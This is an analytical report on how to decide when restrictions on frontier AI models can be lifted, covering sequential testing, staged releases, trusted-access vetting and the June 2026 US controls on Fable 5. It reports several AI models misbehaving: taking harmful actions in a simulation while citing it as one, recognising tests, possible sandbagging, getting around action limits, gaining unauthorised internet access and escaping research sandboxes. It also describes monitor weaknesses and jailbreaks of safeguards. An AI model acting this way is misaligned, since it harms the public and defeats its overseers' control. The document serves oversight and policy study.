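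Adversarial testing, in which people or other models deliberately attack the safeguards, can produce in a week the attempts that would take years to appear in real use. Monitoring real use is still necessary to check that the testers' attacks resemble real ones. If half of real attempts are of a kind the testers never tried, the safeguards' success in testing is evidence only about the other half.

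### Wald's test: when to stop testing

Running a fixed number of trials wastes effort, because a poor safeguard may fail several times in the first twenty. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To use it, the regulator has to say what she means by dangerous and safe. Suppose that a model is dangerous if its safeguards fail in 10% of attacks and safe if they fail in 1%. She starts with a ratio of 1 and, after each attack, multiplies it by

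P(this result if dangerous) / P(this result if safe)

A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.01, or 10. A blocked attack multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, which is the same as dividing it by 1.1.

She also sets two error limits: α, the chance of restricting a safe model, and β, the chance of freeing a dangerous one. Wald's rule is then:

- Restrict the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α.
- Lift the restriction when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α).
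- In between, keep testing.

If she tolerates a 10% chance of restricting a safe model and a 0.1% chance of lifting restrictions on a dangerous one, she restricts when the evidence favors danger by about 10 to 1 (0.999/0.1) and lifts when it favors safety by about 900 to 1 (0.9/0.001).

When the ratio reaches the upper boundary, A, the results are at least A times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. This holds for every series of results that leads to a restriction, so the total chance of restricting a dangerous model, 1 − β, must be at least A times the chance of restricting a safe one, α. The same reasoning with the two models exchanged gives the lower boundary.

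Evidence of 900 to 1 takes only about three times as many trials as evidence of 10 to 1, because the ratios from each trial multiply. About 24 blocked attacks in a row give 10 to 1 evidence of safety, and 72 give 900 to 1. Each successful attack cancels about 24 blocked ones. On average the test takes about 90 trials if the model is safe and about 25 if it is dangerous, while a test of fixed length with the same error limits would need 108.

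The starting odds matter too. If the model was as likely to be dangerous as safe before the test, evidence favoring safety by 900 to 1 leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is dangerous. If the model was 10 times as likely to be dangerous as safe, the same evidence leaves about a 1.1% chance, slightly above the 1% at which the rule in the previous example (C = 1 and H = 99) would allow lifting.

A regulator who has restricted a model on 10 to 1 evidence must also decide whether the old results still count. If the developer has replaced the safeguards, the earlier failures came from a system that no longer exists, and she can reset the ratio to 1. Lifting the restriction then takes 72 blocked attacks in a row. If the developer claims only that the first estimate was too high, the system is the same and the old results still count. The ratio then has to fall from 10 to 1/900, a factor of 9,000,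 which takes 96 blocked attacks in a row.

Setting the two definitions requires judgement, because many safeguards will fall between them. One that fails in 4% of attacks is neither safe nor dangerous, and with these error limits Wald's test would lead to restrictions more often than not. The regulator should set the "dangerous" rate at the lowest failure rate that she considers unacceptable, because the 0.1% limit doesn't cover safeguards that fail less often than that. The limit also holds only if the trials are independent.

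### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour there is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, only 30 useful trials remain and the bound is 10%.

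Bad behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In Anthropic's simulation of the July incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the lower rate to the real world. The real-world rate could be close to zero, or the models could be using the simulation as an excuse, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

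Testers can separate these explanations by changing what the model sees. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it.

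A regulator can require this kind of comparison before she accepts a clean record. If the failure rate is the same whether or not the model has good reason to think it is being tested, the record probably applies outside the test too. If the rates differ, she should use the rate from the more realistic version and count only those trials in n.

The problem is smaller for misuse than for a model that acts without authorisation. A classifier that screens requests is separate from the model, and an attacker's prompt looks the same to it in a test and in real use. Ability tests are more vulnerable, because a model could deliberately do badly on them and make the first estimate of its danger seem too high.

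### Testers employed by the developer

Developers know their own systems best and can test them earliest, but they also have the most to gain when a restriction ends. An honest tester who stops looking once the results are good enough is probably a bigger worry than a dishonest one. Anthropic's own search missed its fourth incident, which it found later while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

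A pilot review at OpenAI shows that outside testers can add a lot, though the public may learn little from the review. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI later told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

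OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. METR had better terms for an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers couldn't see the removed material in that case either, but METR could assure them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

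Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that companies should be accountable to outsiders for whether they have enough evidence for their claims about risk. Outside reviewers can judge this without repeating every test. Checking whether the developer set the pass mark in advance, counted every failure and chose hard enough attacks takes far less time than running 30,000 trials. The regulator should still have outsiders run some attacks themselves, because a reviewer who only reads the results can't easily tell what the developer failed to try.

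### What ended the laboratories' own suspensions

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work in 2026 and then had to decide when to resume. They based those decisions mostly on improved safeguards.

| Suspended work | When it resumed | Main reason for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal access to a model built for long tasks | Several weeks before 20 July | The new monitoring did better in a replay of past failures |
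| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, as it announced on 18 August; the largest run restarted on 28 August | New security and monitoring requirements were in place |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days | It had repaired weaknesses that its own AI agents found |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August | It had set out practices for outside partners to follow |

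The earliest of these decisions had the most direct test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and had got around limits on its actions. OpenAI retested the model with new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

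The replay compared the old and new safeguards on cases that mattered, but there were too few cases to establish a low failure rate, and OpenAI had built the new safeguards with those same failures in mind. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays without failures may not have tested the safeguards at all. The weeks without incident afterwards are weak evidence because access was still limited and monitored. All this was probably enough to justify a return to limited access, which OpenAI could withdraw again, but it would not have justified general release.

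After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed work in August, deciding on each workload separately. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. If the new monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI restarted the large run once the new requirements were in place, though it continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

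A required measure being in place is evidence that the developer has done the work, but not that the work was sufficient. OpenAI had designed its network controls so that a single compromised workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet without permission. Yet a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. This shows that the controls had not covered every route, though it doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake, since OpenAI says it contained the incident.

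OpenAI set conditions in advance for lifting its September suspension. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would first confirm that the fix had closed the gap and do more adversarial testing. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network limits and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming on 1 October.

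This was a harder test than the replay because the agents looked for new weaknesses. But each successful attack showed that the safeguards had failed, so the best evidence for resuming would be the attacks that OpenAI ran after the last repair. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Without the number of attacks that followed the repairs, nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound.

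OpenAI disclosed the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand. METR and Redwood had published their findings the day before the disclosure, but these concerned the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. They had not verified the fixes for the weaknesses found in that review, and their work neither confirms nor contradicts the September repairs.

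Anthropic's suspension followed the July incidents, which happened in an outside partner's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what Anthropic now asks of every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Partners should normally run tests without internet access, check this before each evaluation, state the permitted targets in the prompt and monitor the model as it works. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test.

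These practices address the known cause directly, and if partners follow them, the same mistake is unlikely to recur. But Anthropic published only instructions, with no results from partners who had tried them. It gave more evidence about an earlier suspension. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of those in use for problems, and readmitted each only after a repair and a new certification. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use too long.

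Anthropic lifted its restrictions in stages. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others were on hold until a better classifier was ready. It had also resumed external cyber evaluations while still planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. If METR finds a cause that the new practices don't address, Anthropic will have to decide whether to suspend the evaluations again.

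## Lifting in stages

Anthropic resumed its suspended work one piece at a time. A regulator can open a restricted model to the public the same way, which may let her end a restriction that she could not safely end in one step.

Suppose that new safeguards have reduced the estimated risk if the restriction is lifted to 3 deaths a year, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the testers overlooked a method of attack, in which case the true figure is 100. The expected risk is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100, or 12.7 deaths a year. This is well above the lifting threshold (L) of 4, so the regulator can't open the model to everyone. But she could open it for three months to a group that contains 5% of the people likely to misuse it, with an expected toll of 12.7 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.16 deaths. She closes access again if an overlooked method is discovered, and lowers her risk estimate if none is.

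The step produces evidence that the full restriction would not have, but how far the estimate falls depends on how likely the step was to expose the problem. If that chance was 50%, three months with no sign of the problem lower the probability of an overlooked method from 10% to about 5%, and the expected risk to 8.1, which is still too high. To bring the risk below 4, the step needs about a 91% chance of exposing any overlooked method. Four steps with a 50% chance each would also be enough, provided that each tests something different.

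The regulator must also be able to go back, so no step should involve handing over the weights, even to a few partners.

### What to settle before each step

The users who are safest to admit first also teach the regulator the least about misuse. A few hundred vetted security teams will soon show how often the classifiers interrupt legitimate work and how the model behaves on long tasks, but hardly any of them will attack it. The regulator therefore needs hired attackers to test the public version while the vetted users work with their own version.

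The developer can open one kind of task to all users instead of opening every task to a few. Attackers then have access too, so this tests the safeguards under real conditions while the most dangerous tasks stay closed.

The regulator should remove safeguards one at a time where she can. If she removes two together and something goes wrong, she won't know which one to put back.

The length of the wait is harder to choose. In the invented example from earlier sections, about ten people a year make a serious attempt to misuse the model, and showing that the safeguards are good enough takes 36 attempts without a failure. Reaching 36 attempts would take more than three years even if the model were open to everyone, and 72 years if 5% of attackers were admitted. No realistic stage can last that long, so most of the evidence about attackers has to come from adversarial tests. The stage should last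 long enough for more common signs of trouble, such as new jailbreaks or suspicious accounts, to appear and for someone to investigate them.

The regulator should write down in advance which results would stop the next step (perhaps a backlog of uninvestigated alerts) and which would reverse the last one (perhaps a universal jailbreak). She should also compare the total risk after each step with L.

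### GPT-2, published in four sizes

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. On 14 February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

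In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

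OpenAI could not reverse any of the four steps, because each one published weights. It could only withhold the next size, and seeing little misuse of a small model over the summer was weak evidence about a larger one. The delay also lost much of its value in August, when two recent Brown University graduates published their own replication of the full-size model.

### Anthropic's sequence in 2026

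Anthropic has kept the weights of its Mythos models private, so its steps were reversible. They varied the users, the tasks and the safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic opened | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview, for 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | The whole model, for everyone else |
| 2 June | The same model, for about 150 more organisations | The whole model, for everyone else |
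| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners | On Fable 5, almost all biology and most advanced cyber work |
| 7 August | Everyday health and educational biology on Fable 5 | Virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| 21 August | Security scans and suggested patches from Mythos 5 | Direct use of Mythos 5 by those customers |
| 1 September | Finding software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 | Writing exploits, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs |
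| 6 October | Three tiers of vetted cyber access, including Mythos 5.1 | Offensive work, for users in the lowest tier |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Writing exploits, penetration testing and most biology research |

#### From a closed group to the public

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, gives its large increase in capabilities as the reason for not releasing it generally. Anthropic chose defenders as the first users. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and describes how they would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. It made general access to models of Mythos Preview's class depend on progress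 with those safeguards, but did not specify how well they had to perform.

Starting with defenders can make the next step safer, because later attackers can't use the flaws that defenders have fixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round of work on the Firefox browser had left fewer and subtler bugs. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures, so a better model can undo part of this gain. Biological vulnerabilities can't be fixed as quickly as software flaws.

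The second group of users included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that wider release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It called making them both strong and precise a major challenge.

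A week later Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version. This was possible partly because Anthropic had accepted less precise safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but on Fable 5 classifiers sent most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. More than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

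A broad filter like this is a sensible first step because a developer that can't yet distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapon maker can block both and still serve programmers. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. US export controls soon interrupted the sequence, taking Fable 5 offline from 12 to 30 June.

#### Narrower filters and limited outputs

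Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the biology filter. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content, with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Staff then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most of the requests it let through, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results, came from the safety margin.

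Professional research stayed restricted because the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic's example is live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Even a highly precise classifier can't tell from the text of a request which purpose the work serves, so Anthropic planned to admit researchers by checking who they are.

Later in August, Anthropic let customers of its Claude Security product scan their code with Mythos 5, without relying on a better filter or a check of each user. Customers received only a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person had to approve each patch. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting people prompt a model directly. An attacker could still submit someone else's code as his own, or hide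 instructions in it, but he would be much less able to steer the model.

#### Finding flaws without exploiting them

On 1 September Anthropic changed its cyber rules for the public. It announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the new model could look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the programs that use a vulnerability to break in. SecurityWeek had reported the same rule for the weaker Claude Opus 5 in July, so Anthropic had first tried the rule where less was at stake, much as it had planned in April.

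The rule favours defenders, who can repair a flaw once they know where it is, while an attacker still has to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic also kept its restriction on scanning compiled programs. People who own software usually have its source code, whereas someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. But attackers can read open-source code too, and someone who finds a flaw with Fable 5.1 can write the exploit himself or have another model write it. The regulator should therefore assume that attackers will combine tools when estimating the risk of this step.

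### Looser restrictions on more capable models

Anthropic loosened these restrictions while its models became more capable. It had called Mythos 5.1 its strongest model yet in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skills, up from 61.7%, and rediscovered 89.6% of known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3%. Its success rate in designing proteins rose from 79.1% to 85.1%. Help Net Security reports that over the same period, cyber blocks on the public version fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

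Combined with the earlier cuts, this leaves cyber blocks at roughly 16% of their June level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at roughly 9% (0.15 × 0.6). These figures are rough because Anthropic did not measure every cut in the same way. Its 85% figure referred to biology requests in general in August, but to harmless requests about medicine and elementary biology in September.

Anthropic attributes the change to more precise safeguards, which is plausible for everyday biology but only part of the explanation in cybersecurity. It described the change in September both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. It acknowledged that some of the reduction came from allowing people to search for vulnerabilities. Requests to do so counted as too risky in August and as harmless in September, even if the classifier recognised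 them equally well on both dates.

#### How many harmful requests get through?

The developer can't answer this question from a fall in blocks, because nearly all the blocked requests are harmless. Suppose that users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that the first classifier blocks 100,000, including 99 of the harmful ones. Its replacement blocks 15,000, a fall of 85%. If those still include 99 harmful requests, users avoid 85,000 needless blocks with no loss of safety. If they include only 80, the new classifier misses 20 harmful requests instead of one.

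Anthropic published no such miss rate with the August change. It wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The September announcement has no rate either, but Anthropic reported that attacks on the cyber safeguards by two outside organisations, and an automated test by the security company Gray Swan, produced no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic said Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

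If the model has improved, equally robust safeguards are not enough to keep the risk constant, because safeguards have to improve as fast as the model does. If the chance that the safeguards fail (f) stays the same and the model's help to an attacker (Δp) rises by 24%, as the CyScenarioBench score did, a risk of 3 deaths a year becomes 3.7. A second improvement of the same size raises it to 4.6, which is above L. These figures only illustrate the direction, since a benchmark score does not measure Δp.

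Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 are more capable in biology than their predecessors but remain below the next threshold in its policy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi agrees with this judgement for Mythos 5.2 but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 for teams using Claude Opus 5.5. Without a figure fixed in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether 15 days is close to the limit.

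Outside testers could also check the miss rate without publishing their prompts. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong post on Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although outsiders had reviewed other kinds of risk. Real attempts at misuse may be common enough to matter. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* mentions that in September Anthropic reported examples of its systems being potentially useful to people working towards biological weapons, though the claim met some scepticism.

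Anthropic also has a commercial reason to reduce blocks. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Customers notice and complain about false positives, but they don't see the harmful requests that get through. A rule for staged lifting should therefore require the developer to report the rates of both errors before each step, measured on the same requests before and after the change.

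The stages also produce evidence that tests can't. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This is less of a problem with records of real work by a limited group of users.

### OpenAI's steps with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

OpenAI took fewer and faster steps with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, it limited the model to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20 of them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

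Thirteen days with 20 customers can reveal faults that appear in ordinary work, but almost nothing about attackers. Even if everyone had access and attackers made ten serious attempts a year, an average of only 0.36 attempts would occur in thirteen days. But the preview gave the government time to examine the model. OpenAI accepted it as a temporary arrangement and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with no law or process to guide them.

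OpenAI already ran a trusted-access programme for cyber work. When it released Astra, it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group. OpenAI also seems to have a separate version for cyber work, since Anthropic's November comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists OpenAI's CyScenarioBench result under a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

The two companies have thus reached a similar arrangement in different ways. Each offers the public a model with its most dangerous functions blocked and gives vetted users fuller access, which makes much of the risk depend on the vetting.

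### Who gets trusted access

Anthropic's programme for security work is the better documented of the two. Until October it had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced that single level, as of early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
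| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None; the US government takes part in the review |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2 and loosen only the cyber safeguards, so the biology filter is the same for a penetration tester as for anyone else. Some acts, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain prohibited in every tier. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier.

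Anthropic has continued to widen the programme. In October it was not yet reviewing applications from companies that wanted to build security products on these models. By December it was accepting them for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. From 15 December, however, it no longer lets users in the lowest tier log in with long-lived digital keys.

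Scientists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the programme as recently expanded and invites organisations in biomedical research to apply. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research, while safeguards in other fields stay in place.

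#### False identities

Vetting has to be very good if the people who pass it face few safeguards. In the invented example, attackers would cause 40 deaths a year without classifiers and 3 with them. If all of them apply for trusted access and a share v of them get the model without classifiers, the total is

40v + 3(1 − v)

This stays below 4 only if v is less than 2.7%, so the checks must stop more than 97% of attackers. A tier that keeps some classifiers can use weaker checks.

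Anthropic requires a government photo ID from individuals and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. These checks only confirm that a person or company exists, so a malicious applicant could pass them. The higher tiers therefore require evidence of past work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show a recent contract, test report or client reference. An attacker could meet these conditions, but would need time and accomplices.

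A refused applicant may reapply after seven days. If the check caught nine out of ten impostors each time, and reviewers ignored earlier refusals, an impostor would have a 52% chance of getting in within seven applications. Reviewers should therefore keep a record of every refusal and require stronger evidence for each new application.

The regulator also can't rely on the model to detect false claims of permission. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. A vetted user who lies about having permission to attack a network may well get the model's help, so someone has to check permission for the particular job as well as the user's identity.

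#### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over the account of an honest user who passed the check gets that user's access without being checked. The risk grows with the number of users. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, an organisation with 25 users has a 2.5% chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 5,000 has a 99% chance. This is a good reason for the limits on the upper tiers. The lowest tier has no default limit, which is a weakness.

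Anthropic tries to make theft harder and to limit how long its effects last. Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they use company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant login. The program also requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can look for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access. But monitoring is harder in this program than on the public model, because an authorised penetration test and a real break-in involve many of the same steps.

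Attackers may not need to steal accounts if they can open enough of their own. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. These ordinary accounts are much easier to get than vetted ones, but they show that some attackers are organised enough to defeat checks that examine one account at a time.

#### Honest users left outside

Stricter checks keep out more attackers, but also more honest people. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, however good they are, and a new firm has to wait a year or get an accreditation. The free version of Claude isn't eligible for even the lowest tier.

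Foreign users face further obstacles. In the October version of its rules, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are real risks, but an honest company can't remove them by improving its security. In June, Project Glasswing's expansion covered more than fifteen countries. But when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit others.

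The power to choose who gets access is valuable in itself. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, and a security firm they refuse has to compete with firms they accept. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply, but describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. A regulator that relies on trusted access could require reasons for each refusal and publish acceptance rates by country and size of organisation. If small or foreign applicants are refused far more often than others with similar evidence, the checks are probably measuring something other than risk.

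## A worked case: the US controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government interrupted Anthropic's staged release. It had never limited the release of a leading AI model, so it had to decide for the first time when to lift such a limit. It never stated either threshold, U or L, but its letters and public statements show roughly what it asked for at each point.

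### From release to withdrawal in four days

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public behind classifiers, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to vetted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and the government had not objected.

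Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

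According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

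| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign nationals; offline for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still offline | No licence needed for more than 100 listed US institutions |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back online for the public, with a new classifier | Still only for US organisations that the government had approved |

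On paper the order limited who could use the models, but in practice it withdrew them, which is a much heavier restriction and calls for a higher U. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. Even if it did, a regulator should find out what a developer can carry out before choosing a restriction.

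### The risk and the evidence on 12 June

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain why this risk had become too high. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

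The evidence came mainly from Amazon's report. The company's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Officials considered the workaround serious, telling Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A senior White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered.

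Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known, and that weaker models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents.

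Both sides could be right about the facts they cite. The NSA could confirm that the technique worked without showing that it gave attackers anything new. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were easy to find. If the technique also works on hard targets, we can't infer much about how much Fable 5 would help an attacker (Δp) from weaker models' success on easy ones. Testing the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't would settle this. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no such test, and the government has not explained its own evaluation.

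Anthropic also objected to the standard itself, arguing that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model because of one would stop almost all new releases. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers every model, but the administration seems to have had a narrower rule in mind. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Such a rule requires two findings: that the model is above the bar, and that the jailbreak lets the public use the abilities that put it there. Anthropic had more or less made the first finding itself by treating Mythos's hacking skills as too dangerous for general release, so the dispute was about the second.

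#### The complaint about Anthropic's conduct

Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. People close to Anthropic say it never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details of the threat.

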